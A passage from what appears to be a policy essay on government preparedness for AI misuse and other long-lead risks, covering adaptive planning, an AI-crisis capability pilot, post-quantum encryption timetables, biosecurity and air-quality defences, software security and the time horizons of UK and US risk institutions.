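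Some signposts work badly even in water management. Peak river flows vary so much from year to year that rapid climate change could take thirty or forty years to show up clearly in them. Researchers have suggested watching low summer flows instead, which may give an earlier sign. Gradual improvements can also make a later change of direction harder, because each one adds to the country's investment in the existing system.

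The Delta Programme carries out a review every six years and published the results of the first in its plan for 2021. Its commissioner, Co Verdaas, presented the second in September 2026. He advised that carrying on as before "is not an option" and that spending on water would have to rise from about 1% of GDP, or just over €11 billion a year, to at least 2%, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026). He also wants preparations to begin now for replacing the Maeslant storm barrier near Rotterdam, and he wants land use to change where technology will not be enough.

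The scheduled review produced a clear call to change course, as intended. This doesn't prove that the method works better than ordinary planning, because we can't observe how the Netherlands would have fared without it. An official evaluation in 2016 found it too early to judge how useful adaptivity was in carrying out the plans. The 2026 advice also shows that a flexible plan may only postpone very large costs.

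Adaptive planning is harder for AI misuse than for flooding, for two reasons. Attackers look for whatever a government has left undefended, whereas the sea doesn't react to dikes. AI also changes far faster than the climate. Sarma and colleagues warn that even yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

### A pilot for AI crises

Mengesha and colleagues have tried to plan for AI crises without forecasting which crisis will come. They ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, then look for the abilities that recur. American and British officials already do this for other emergencies.

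The pilot covers four classes of threat: AI-enabled biological harm, AI-enabled cyber harm, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. For each class, the team chose three yes-or-no features and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. The biological scenarios, for example, vary by whether someone intends the harm, whether the user has authority to use the AI for that purpose, and whether few or many people have access to the AI. Four classes should give 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

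The team then listed 65 capabilities a government might need, such as containing a deployed AI system or acting jointly with other countries. For each scenario, raters answered three yes-or-no questions about each capability, which the paper calls gates: whether the crisis creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored, from 1 to 3, how much the capability would help and how much harm using it would do. Strategies differ in how they combine these answers.

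| Decision rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it... |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst case | meets the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human existence |

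Institutional mobilisation and joint international action ranked highest under nearly all the rules. If that result holds, a government could start on both before deciding how much risk to accept. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which contacts officials already have with AI companies and foreign regulators. Neither step would cost much. They cite research by the think tank Chatham House that found governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, rather than beforehand.

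The exception was the rule that counts only decisive capabilities, under which institutional mobilisation qualified in 4% of scenarios. Containing deployed AI systems qualified in 32%, the highest share. Coordination would help in almost any crisis but would seldom decide the outcome, much like the general response capacity in the small example. The label "institutional mobilisation" is also so broad that it was likely to apply to almost every scenario.

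The raters thought governments would need to prepare all but one of the capabilities in advance. The shortage was smaller for biological and cyber threats, where existing agencies could improvise more of the response, than for loss of control or concentration of power.

These results are very preliminary. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a wide panel of experts. Rating the other 52 could easily change the order. The method also gives only a rough ranking. A government can't use it to decide how to divide its money or when to start spending, and it doesn't measure what any particular government can already do. Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the ranking as tentative, which seems right. The pilot provides stronger evidence that a small team can carry out such an exercise than that its two leading capabilities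 deserve to come first.

### If-then commitments and triggers

A plan that changes course needs a way to decide when, and if-then commitments try to settle this in advance. A company or government names a dangerous capability (the "if") and the protective measures it will take when a model has that capability (the "then"). For example, a company might promise that if a model can give beginners substantial help with biological weapons, it will restrict access and guard the model's parameters more closely. This doesn't require anyone to predict when a model will have the capability. Holden Karnofsky proposed such commitments in 2024 with governments in mind, and leading AI companies have adopted versions of them voluntarily.

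People can disagree, however, about where the threshold should be and whether a model has crossed it. Mengesha and colleagues report that companies' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders have no reliable way to check them. They compare this with climate negotiations, where disagreement over thresholds has made it harder for countries to act together. Commercial pressure adds to the problem. Under the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, any slowdown depends on rivals taking measures that others can verify.

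Even a precise threshold may not produce a response. When AI matched top virologists years earlier than expected, the median forecast of outbreak risk stayed the same. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They therefore advise against "trip wires" that automatically set off a fixed response, because officials cannot know in advance what the right response will be.

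Sarma and colleagues recommend reassessing a plan when AI reaches explicit triggers, such as completing multi-week software projects alone. These triggers are easier to agree on than ones that commit a government to act, but they are also easier to ignore, because officials can reassess a plan and leave it unchanged. People may also dispute whether AI has reached a trigger, especially now that METR's measurements are unreliable for long tasks. The Dutch approach partly avoids this problem because some of its reviews take place on fixed dates.

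In RAND's advice for the period before any trigger, Sarma and colleagues suggest treating forecasts as a source of scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and officials could prepare for very fast AI progress in the same way. Some investments, such as expertise in testing AI models and forums for international coordination, would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Others, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements, make sense only if it arrives soon, so officials should state that assumption and revisit it.

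They also recommend matching each policy to the right kind of evidence. Governments should introduce security measures once someone demonstrates a dangerous capability, before it spreads, but can wait for actual job losses before helping displaced workers. Officials would have to set up the systems for delivering that help years earlier, though, so the problem of lead time remains.

Sarma and colleagues acknowledge the danger that governments could justify almost any amount of spending, because preparing too little for a catastrophe looks so much worse than preparing too much. Excessive caution also does harm, such as by keeping people from pursuing some research, but that harm is hard to see.

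### The probabilities hidden in a list of scenarios

Critics can object that planners who refuse to state probabilities still use them implicitly when they choose which scenarios to consider. In the small example, removing attack B from the table gives the defence against A the lowest maximum regret, at 10 compared with 35 for general capacity. Planners who leave B out are in effect giving it a probability of zero without having to justify that estimate.

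Counting scenarios can also hide probabilities. Suppose someone splits attack A into three versions with the same losses and gives all five futures equal weight. The average loss is now 42 for general capacity and 33 for the defence against A, so the defence now looks better, although nobody has learned anything new about either attack. Mengesha and colleagues note a real example, an American list of emergency capabilities that was skewed towards terrorism because 12 of the 15 scenarios behind it involved terrorism. Climate researchers have similarly objected that when experts decline to give probabilities, people who know less will supply their own.

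Mengesha and colleagues accept that their own list acts as a hidden set of weights. They defend it by saying that they chose the features in advance and looked for a scenario to fit every combination, so anyone can see and challenge their choices. The weights may still be wrong, because half of the combinations for biological threats involve unintended harm, whether or not accidents are as likely as attacks. When several scenarios fitted a combination, the team also picked the most severe one, which favours capabilities for extreme events.

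Lempert's better reply is to bring in probabilities late and as a range. Analysts can test each policy against many sets of probabilities and look for one that does well under most of them. In the small example, they might find that every adviser thinks A is between one and three times as likely as B. The better choice changes at 1.7, which is inside that range, so it would be worth paying for better evidence on how likely A is relative to B. If the advisers' range were three to ten, their disagreement would not affect the choice between the two measures.

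None of this helps with an attack that nobody has listed. General response capacity might help, and so might a review on a fixed date, because someone would have to look at the list again.

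## Which technical defences take years to build and help in most futures?

Quantum-resistant encryption, cleaner indoor air and replacements for unsafe software all take years to put in place, and would be useful even if the attack that planners expect never comes. Other defences are quicker to build or protect against fewer threats. Four tests help to distinguish the two groups.

Lead time matters when choosing which defences to start early, because a government can wait for a warning only if the defence is quick to build. It also matters whether the defence works against threats that nobody has identified. An air filter removes particles whatever virus they carry, whereas screening DNA orders against a list of dangerous sequences catches only orders that resemble something on the list. A third consideration is how useful the defence is if AGI comes late. If AGI arrives in 2060, cleaner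 air will have prevented a lot of ordinary flu by then, while stockpiled equipment may have gone unused.

The last test is how long a defence stays effective, since equipment expires, trained staff leave and attackers find ways round old defences. A stockpile that costs $100 million and lasts five years costs $400 million over twenty years, excluding storage.

### Encryption and Mosca's inequality

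Public-key cryptography lets two computers set up an encrypted connection without first sharing a secret. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve, such as finding which two prime numbers multiply to give a very large number. A big enough quantum computer could solve the problems in use today, so cryptographers have developed replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, that rely on different problems.

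The US National Security Agency (NSA) announced in 2015 that it planned to switch to post-quantum cryptography. In *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2015) advised everyone else to follow over the next decade or so. He had earlier guessed that practical quantum computers were 30 to 40 years away, but dropped that estimate because the NSA was acting as if they would come much sooner. The US standards agency NIST published the main new standards only in 2024, and most organisations still have years of work ahead.

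Mosca argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015) that systems protecting long-term secrets need to switch to new encryption well before a large quantum computer exists. In his rule of thumb, now called Mosca's inequality, *x* is the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years it takes to migrate to new encryption, and *z* is the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some secrets will come out too early. The latest safe time to start is therefore *z* − *x* − *y* years from now.

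| Data must stay secret (*x*) | Migration takes (*y*) | Code broken after (*z*) | Latest safe start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8 years | 15 years | 2 years from now |
| 15 years | 8 years | 15 years | 8 years ago |
| 5 years | 8 years | 10 years | 3 years ago |
| 5 years | 3 years | 10 years | 2 years from now |

How long a message must stay secret matters because an eavesdropper can copy encrypted messages today and read them once the encryption can be broken. In the second row, a message sent in year 7 has to stay secret until year 22, but the eavesdropper can read it from year 15. Migrating faster would protect later messages, but nothing can protect the ones already copied.

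Replacing digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a software update, can usually wait a little longer, because *x* is close to zero for most of them. Someone who breaks a signature scheme in 2040 can forge signatures from then on, but can't use them to deceive a computer in 2030.

Nobody knows *z*. Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* asked 26 experts how likely it was that someone would build a code-breaking quantum computer. The average answer was 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within fifteen, depending on how their broad categories are converted into numbers. In a review with the same title, the consultant Marin Ivezic (2026) notes that the ten-year range had been 14% to 34% a year before. With so few respondents, two or three people changing their minds could shift the average noticeably, and none of the 26 was based in China. Technical estimates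 moved even faster. In 2019 researchers thought that breaking a common code would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. By 2025 the figure was under one million, and a later design reduced it to below 100,000 on aggressive assumptions.

Which end of the range is right hardly matters to someone protecting long-term secrets. Suppose an agency finishes migrating at the end of 2030, and one of its last messages under the old encryption has to stay secret until 2045. The experts thought a code-breaking machine was more likely than not to exist by about 2040.

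### The official timetables

The US dates come from the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, and the UK dates from the NCSC's *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography*. The table also includes purchasing rules and companies' own targets.

| Who | What has to happen | By when |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases use quantum-resistant algorithms | From 1 January 2027 |
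| US federal high-value and high-impact systems | New method for agreeing secret keys | End of 2030 |
| The same systems | New digital signatures | End of 2031 |
| US federal contractors | Compliance with the new standards, under a rule officials have to propose | End of 2030 |
| UK organisations | Find where they use cryptography and make a plan | 2028 |
| UK organisations | Finish the highest-priority work | 2031 |
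| UK organisations | Finish everything | 2035 |
| Google | Its own switch | 2029 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own switch | First half of 2027 |

A small firm that uses ordinary browsers and phones will get most of the new cryptography through routine updates. Large organisations have to find every place where they use cryptography, often in systems extended haphazardly over decades. Factories and utilities have the hardest job. The NCSC notes that some of their connected devices cannot be upgraded, are hard for engineers to reach, or form part of larger products. It advises replacing these devices during other maintenance where possible, which saves money but ties the timetable to how often a company renews its equipment.

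### The findings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged the owners of national security systems to speed up. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that gave part of the reason. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's new standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

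Both companies had planned to finish their own migrations several years from now. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. The NSA did not set a new final date. Its purchasing rule for January was already in place, and the June order had already moved the main federal deadline from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The NSA told owners to list their public-key algorithms, modernise the systems that manage them and deal with equipment they cannot patch. Eight large technology companies supported the government's call in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*).

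The UK kept its timetable even though the NCSC called for urgent action from organisations with high-value data and critical systems. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* confirms that the target for these organisations' most important work is still the start of 2031. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, recommended "a measured approach" for most users. This advice is defensible because a badly configured new system can be less secure than the old one.

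Outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are without the details. But two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so it seems likely that others will find some too, including people who do not report them.

The findings show the risk of planning around one expected date. Suppose an organisation expected quantum computers in 2040 and planned to finish its migration in 2035. The five-year margin would allow for some error in the quantum forecast, but not for someone breaking the old encryption without a quantum computer. In Mosca's inequality, *z* is the earliest date on which anyone can break the code by any method. If the chance of a quantum computer within ten years is 28% to 49%, and there is a hypothetical, independent 15% chance of a mathematical break, the combined chance is about 39% to 57%.

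Organisations that started early for the wrong reason are still better off, because the same switch protects them against both dangers. The quantum forecast was a good reason to start, but a poor guide to how late they could finish. A safer plan would protect the most sensitive data first, aim to finish before the earliest plausible break, and do the slow preparatory work early so that the organisation can speed up later.

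The new standards may also weaken. Just before the NSA's announcement, Anthropic released separate work on the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto reports that Anthropic found no practical way to break either, but became "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how researchers using an Anthropic model had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant signature method, earlier in the year. No production system was affected. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought AI had become good at breaking codes at about the best possible time, because cryptographers were still choosing replacements. His argument applies less to organisations that have already built one of the replacements into their hardware.

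The NCSC recommends cryptographic agility, the ability to change algorithms without rebuilding the whole system. Its *Cryptographic agility* warns that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. Agility costs more at first, but it protects systems if everyone turns out to have migrated to the wrong algorithm.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Members of an industry group founded in 2009 do this voluntarily, and by the usual estimate they have about 80% of the world's capacity. That figure overstates the protection, because the remaining suppliers may not check at all. In 2024 the United States required federally funded buyers to use suppliers that screen, but a 2025 executive order required officials to revise or replace the rules.

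Screening costs little compared with the other biological defences. Non-profit organisations provide free software, so much of the remaining cost is for staff to review suspicious orders. A company can start screening within months, though a law covering every supplier may take years.

The main evidence that screening would help is still the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. Experts put the yearly risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1.25%, or 0.4% with a package of safeguards that included screening. Their baseline, without the risk added by AI, was 0.3%, so on those figures the safeguards would remove nearly 90% of the added risk. Over ten years, the total risk would be about 4% instead of 12%. The reduction of 0.85 percentage points would mean at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year.

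Screening does not account for all of this, because the package also included AI models' own safeguards and required companies to keep the parameters of their leading models private. The best open-weight models are only months behind, so that secrecy would be hard to maintain for twenty years. The 1.25% forecast also assumed that novices would succeed far more often than they did in Active Site's laboratory trial. But if AI does remove the need for skill, controlling materials becomes more important, and screening is one of the few ways to do it.

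Screening does poorly on two of the tests because it works best against known dangers and needs constant updating. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that existing software had missed many AI-designed variants of known toxins, and that updated software caught most of them. Machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory could also reduce the share of DNA that passes through a screening company. A government should adopt screening soon because it is cheap, but it should not count on a system from 2027 still working well in 2040.

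### Finding an unknown pathogen

Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or a swab from a patient, so it can reveal a new pathogen, whereas ordinary laboratory tests look for known ones. Chinese laboratories used it to identify the virus behind COVID-19 within weeks of the first recognised cases, but they were testing patients who were already seriously ill. There is much less evidence that routine sequencing of sewage would give a useful warning before doctors notice an outbreak.

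A new virus is hard to detect in sewage because it makes up a tiny part of any sample. Suppose it accounts for one in 100 million fragments when 1% of a city is infected, and proportionately less before that. Suppose also that a laboratory reads a billion fragments a day and needs to see 100 from the virus in total before it can be confident. If infections double every four days, the laboratory will raise the alarm when about 1.7% of the city is infected. Reading ten times as many fragments would let it raise the alarm roughly 13 days earlier, at about 0.17%. At an assumed $1,000 per billion fragments, this would raise one site's yearly bill from $365,000 to $3.65 million.

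Thirteen days of extra warning could be very valuable to a government that has prepared for an outbreak, but one without protective equipment or a plan for isolating cases could do little with the time.

The US has tested samples from international travellers and aircraft since 2021, but mostly for known pathogens and at too few sites to protect the whole country. A national system needs trained analysts, agreements for sharing data and someone with the authority to act on an uncertain result, so the eight years assumed for the hypothetical laboratory network is plausible. After a decade without a serious outbreak, its budget would be easy to cut, so the system would probably decay.

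### Respirators and indoor air

A respirator protects its wearer against airborne pathogens even when nobody knows which pathogen is spreading. American workplace regulators assume that a properly fitted half-face respirator reduces what the wearer breathes in by a factor of ten. Masks protect whole populations much less, because many people wear them badly or not at all. In a randomised trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages during the COVID-19 pandemic, a promotion campaign raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42% and reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9%. The villagers wore cloth or surgical masks, so the trial does not show how well good respirators would protect trained staff.

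Stockpiles mainly need money and routine upkeep. Many respirators in the American national stockpile had passed their expiry dates when COVID-19 arrived. A country that wanted to protect ten million essential workers for six months would need 1.8 billion disposable respirators, assuming each worker used one a day. At $1 each and with a shelf life of five years, they would cost $360 million a year. Reusable respirators that cost $40 with spare filters and last ten years would cost $40 million a year. These prices are only illustrative, but the difference is large enough to make reusable respirators attractive. A government could build either stockpile in one to three years before an emergency, but during one it would have to compete with other buyers for supplies.

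Cleaning indoor air takes longer. The standard Wells–Riley model gives a person's chance of infection in a shared room as 1 − e^(−*D*/*Q*), where *D* depends on how much virus infected people release, how fast the person breathes and how long they stay, and *Q* is the flow of clean air. If the chance is 30% with present ventilation, doubling the flow of clean air reduces it to 16%, and a fivefold increase reduces it to 7%. The first increases in airflow reduce the risk most, so a government with limited money should usually start with the worst-ventilated rooms.

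The evidence from real buildings is less clear than the model. A study of schools in the Marche region of Italy found about three-quarters fewer COVID-19 infections in classrooms with mechanical ventilation, but these classrooms may have differed in other ways. Ultraviolet lamps can also disable airborne germs, but a randomised trial in South Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no clear fall in respiratory infections on its main measure. People also catch infections in rooms without lamps, so the effect of treating one building is hard to detect.

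American health officials have recommended at least five air changes an hour since 2023, but many buildings were not designed for this. If owners replace ventilation systems every twenty years, and a rule starting in 2028 requires better ones at each replacement, about 40% of buildings will comply by 2036 and 90% by 2046. Portable filters can cover some rooms within weeks, but they are noisy and someone has to keep changing the filters.

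Respirators and better indoor air can together stop an epidemic that neither would stop alone. If each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others, a measure that cuts transmission by 40% lowers that to 1.5, and the epidemic keeps growing. Two such measures lower it to 0.9, and the epidemic shrinks. This assumes that their effects multiply, which is optimistic when the same people ignore both.

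### Safer software

The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. In *Cyber chief*, it blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses that AI can find and exploit. More than 100 companies warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A ten-year programme to rewrite software cannot meet such a deadline, so faster patching has to come first.

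Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most errors in which a program reads or overwrites the wrong part of a computer's memory. Older languages such as C allow these errors, and attackers can exploit them. Microsoft and Google have each traced about 70% of the serious flaws in some of their products to these errors. As Google wrote more of its new Android code in memory-safe languages, the share of Android vulnerabilities caused by memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Google didn't have to rewrite most of the old code, partly because engineers gradually find and fix its flaws.

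The Android result suggests that governments can get much of the benefit cheaply by requiring safe languages for new software. It is less reassuring about old industrial systems, where an AI model might find in a week flaws that engineers had not looked for in twenty years. Memory safety also does not protect against weak passwords or flaws in a program's design.

Engineers can use formal verification to prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. The best-known example is seL4, the core of a small operating system. Proving its 8,700 lines of C correct took about 20 person-years. At that rate, 30 million lines, roughly the size of the Linux kernel, would take about 69,000 person-years. Governments have therefore had reason to reserve the method for small components whose failure would be disastrous.

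In one US military research programme, engineers used seL4 in an unmanned helicopter, and professional attackers with access to one part of its computer could not reach the flight controls. This is good evidence for isolating critical parts, though it comes from only a few systems. A proof also covers only what its authors specified, so a proven program can still fail if they forgot a requirement or the hardware behaves unexpectedly.

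Faster patching can prevent many attacks, because attackers often use flaws that the software's maker has already fixed. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, 59 days before the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. Installing patches within two weeks would have protected most of those trusts. A hospital can speed up patching on its office computers within a year or two if it pays for the staff, but patching a scanner may require the manufacturer's approval each time, and a water plant may have to stop a pump to install a patch. Patching is continuous work, and it does not help against a flaw only the attacker knows about.

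### What AI can speed up

The signatories of the August letter also pointed out that AI already gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). AI agents can search code for old cryptography, translate programs into safer languages and write tests. Formal verification of software may gain the most. It uses tools similar to those behind GPT-6 Astra's check of the Navier–Stokes solution. If AI cut the labour per line by a factor of 100, verifying a Linux-sized system would take 690 person-years instead of 69,000, which a large company could afford. People would still have to decide what the software should do and check that the specification describes it correctly.

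Physical work is harder to speed up. A utility's ten-year migration might take five years of analysis and programming, then two years of procurement, then three years of replacing equipment. If AI makes the analysis and programming five times faster, the project takes six years. Even if AI does that part instantly, the project still takes five. This limit is known in computing as Amdahl's law. As some parts of a job get faster, the parts that don't take up more of the total time.

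This probably explains why Anthropic and OpenAI can plan to finish in months while the UK allows until 2035. The two companies run mostly modern systems and employ many programmers, whereas a water company has to send staff to its pumps. Institutions also cause delays. The NCSC expected final post-quantum standards for important internet protocols only around 2027, and the US executive order gave officials 180 days just to propose a rule for contractors. Agencies would still have to consult people and agree on the rule, even though AI can draft it in minutes.

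Governments can shorten some of these delays without AI. They can buy equipment with replaceable cryptography, approve standard ventilation designs, and sign contracts with respirator factories before an emergency. They can also schedule upgrades for when equipment is due to be replaced anyway. A pump controller bought in 2027 that cannot accept new cryptographic algorithms may still be running in 2045, so purchasing rules deserve early attention even when the rest of a programme can wait.

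Attackers benefit from faster programming too, and they do not have to wait for procurement. If AI shortens a defender's software work from five years to one but lets attackers exploit the flaw behind a new patch within hours instead of weeks, a utility with old hardware could end up less safe. Early access to new models can help defenders with the code, but they will still have to replace the hardware.

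The table compares the defences. The lead times are rough judgements for a rich country, and those for software assume much help from AI.

| Defence | Lead time | Against threats nobody has named | Worth if AGI comes late | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum-resistant encryption | Months for modern systems, 5–10 years for old equipment | Good against any attack on the old mathematics | High, because of quantum computers | New algorithms may weaken, so systems need agility |
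| DNA-order screening | Months for a company, years for a law | Weak | Moderate | Fast without constant updates |
| Sequencing for unknown pathogens | 3–8 years | Good if the pathogen shows up in the samples | High, because of natural outbreaks | Staff and funding drift away |
| Reusable respirators | 1–3 years | Good against anything airborne | Moderate | About ten years, then replacement |
| Cleaner indoor air | Weeks for portable filters, 10–20 years for buildings | Good against anything airborne | High, because of ordinary infections | Slow with maintenance |
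| Memory-safe software | Immediate for new code, 3–10 years for old | Good against one large class of flaws | High | Slow |
| Formal verification | 1–5 years for critical components | Good within what the proof covers | High for critical components | Each change to the code needs a new proof |
| Faster patching | 1–2 years for office systems, 10 or more for old equipment | Weak until someone finds and fixes the flaw | High | Immediate if the work stops |

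## How far ahead do public institutions look, and which ones are missing?

British officials assess the likelihood of deliberate attacks over the next two years. The American government used to publish a forecast of the next fifteen to twenty years, but stopped in 2025. Some of the defences a country might want in 2040 take ten years or more to put in place, so officials who look two years ahead will tend to start them too late.

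### Two years for attacks, five for accidents

The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified ranking of risks to the country. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes, and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The 2026 edition, published in July, contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials estimate the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of all others over five, because malicious threats can change much more quickly.

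That is a good reason not to score an attack in 2040, but the short period can also make an attack look less serious than an equally likely accident when officials plot both on one chart. An accident with a 2% chance each year has a 9.6% chance over five years, which scores 4 for likelihood. An attack with the same yearly chance has a 4% chance over two years, which scores 3. The table applies the register's scale to three hypothetical attacks.

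| Chance of attack | Over 2 years | Score | Over 20 years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% every year | 0.6% | 2 | 5.8% | 4 |
| 2% every year | 4.0% | 3 | 33% | 5 |
| None for nine years, then 2% a year | 0% | None | 20% | 4 |

The last row describes an attack that is not a risk over a two-year period because it depends on an AI capability nobody has yet.

A risk also has to qualify for the assessment. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published an internal guide, apparently from before a 2022 revision, under which an event generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this floor and the two-year limit exclude the novel risks that advanced AI creates. The floor itself is very low, though. The median forecast of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, which is 300 times higher. Even 0.005%, the upper limit of the lowest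 quarter of answers, is five times higher. (Those forecasts covered the whole world, so the chance of serious harm in Britain would be somewhat lower.)

An attack could also qualify without a probability if officials had credible evidence that someone intended to carry it out and was able to, and that Britain was vulnerable. For AI misuse in the 2030s, the need for this evidence is a bigger obstacle than the floor. Nobody in 2026 can carry out an attack that needs a model from 2035, and no intelligence agency can study the intentions of a group that doesn't exist yet. Officials could set a risk aside if they had too little evidence to assess it.

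The UK government's *Fact Sheet 2* says that the first National Security Risk Assessment, in 2010, covered twenty years, although ministers chose their top priorities for the next five. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (January 2023), a member of a Lords committee that had examined the risk assessment system complained that "we have rarely been thinking beyond a two-year timeframe".

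### AI as a chronic risk

British officials distinguish acute risks, which need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which do damage gradually over many years. They treat AI mainly as a chronic risk. In February 2026 the minister, Dan Jarvis, was asked in Parliament whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. He replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The guide to the 2026 edition adds that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch, and departments have to explain how AI could worsen the acute risks they are responsible for.

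This makes some sense, because hospitals would treat the victims of an epidemic much the same way whether or not the attacker had used AI. But AI could change how many attacks happen at once, and a response team large enough for one attack may not cope with ten. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Britain can currently prepare for a sudden AI crisis only through the National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of how well the government could respond to emergencies. The review covered 23 response capabilities in 2026.

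The UK government has assessed chronic risks separately only since July 2025, in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 of them. It had dropped these risks from its classified assessment in 2022, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, so they had no equivalent assessment for about three years. The new analysis gives no probabilities because officials found that probabilistic methods work less well for systemic, long-lasting risks.

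The four-page entry on AI mentions that AI could help design biological weapons, and that open models could make less skilled attackers more dangerous. Its longer-term uncertainties are about jobs and an arms race between countries. The document also has a workshop exercise in which an organisation imagines the consequences of a scenario up to twenty years ahead. A company or council could learn from the exercise, but it does not give any department a list of things to build by a certain date.

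The Government Office for Science has also published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes five possible worlds, from one where progress slows to one where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The office gives no likelihoods and assumes that the UK government does nothing new, so that departments can test their policies against each world. "Open Frontier" is probably the most useful of the five for planning against misuse, because the danger remains even though AI progress slows. Capable models spread widely in this scenario, and security measures struggle to contain many of the harms.

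However, the scenarios stop at 2030, and the hypothetical laboratory network would not open until 2035 if ministers ordered it in 2027. The office also took until April 2025 to publish its first set of scenarios, which it had developed in 2023, and AI had changed a great deal by then.

### What it cost to expect influenza

Influenza topped the UK's risk register, but officials expected far less harm from other new diseases. The 2017 edition estimated that an outbreak of such a disease might cause up to 100 deaths, a figure the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has highlighted. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

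The UK government based its purchases on the disease it expected, influenza. Between 2006 and 2013 it spent about £424 million on the influenza drug Tamiflu, which does not work against coronaviruses. In its 2011 strategy, the government assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so it did not prepare for mass testing and contact tracing. In March 2020 officials stopped testing most people with symptoms outside hospitals because they had too few tests. The government has since accepted that it was not as prepared as it should have been, although nobody can say how many deaths a better plan would have prevented.

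Some of the influenza planning was still useful. Officials had drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic and adapted it for COVID-19.

The 2026 register prepares for "disease X", a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. It puts the chance at 5% to 25% over five years, or 19% to 68% over twenty if the yearly chance stays the same. The planning now covers all five routes by which diseases spread, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Officials are also considering several scenarios for each risk, and plan to change their method from 2027. Planning for a range of threats matters for AI misuse too, because a government that prepares for one vividly imagined attack could repeat the influenza mistake.

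### The end of Global Trends

American intelligence analysts began publishing *Global Trends* in the late 1990s. Every four years, usually around the start of a presidential term, they described how the world might change over the next fifteen to twenty years. The 2017 edition included a fictional account of a pandemic in 2023 that sharply reduced international travel. The date was off by only three years, but the United States still entered 2020 badly prepared, so a good long-range report isn't enough by itself.

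In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, closed the Strategic Futures Group, which produced the series, and abandoned the 2025 edition. In a *Fact Sheet*, her office (ODNI) accused the group of neglecting its purpose and pushing a partisan agenda, and concluded that the draft broke professional standards of analysis and "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". Gabbard also told the intelligence agencies' research arm to work on near-term problems instead of long-term concepts that might never be relevant. That agency had sponsored the forecasting tournament in which Tetlock's superforecasters first proved themselves.

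Critics saw the closure itself as political. Former officials told *The New York Times* that the report's warnings about climate change were awkward for an administration that supports fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, denied that the series had ever followed a political agenda and said the country might be less prepared without it. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* adds that a later administration would struggle to restart the series because a new team would need months to gather material.

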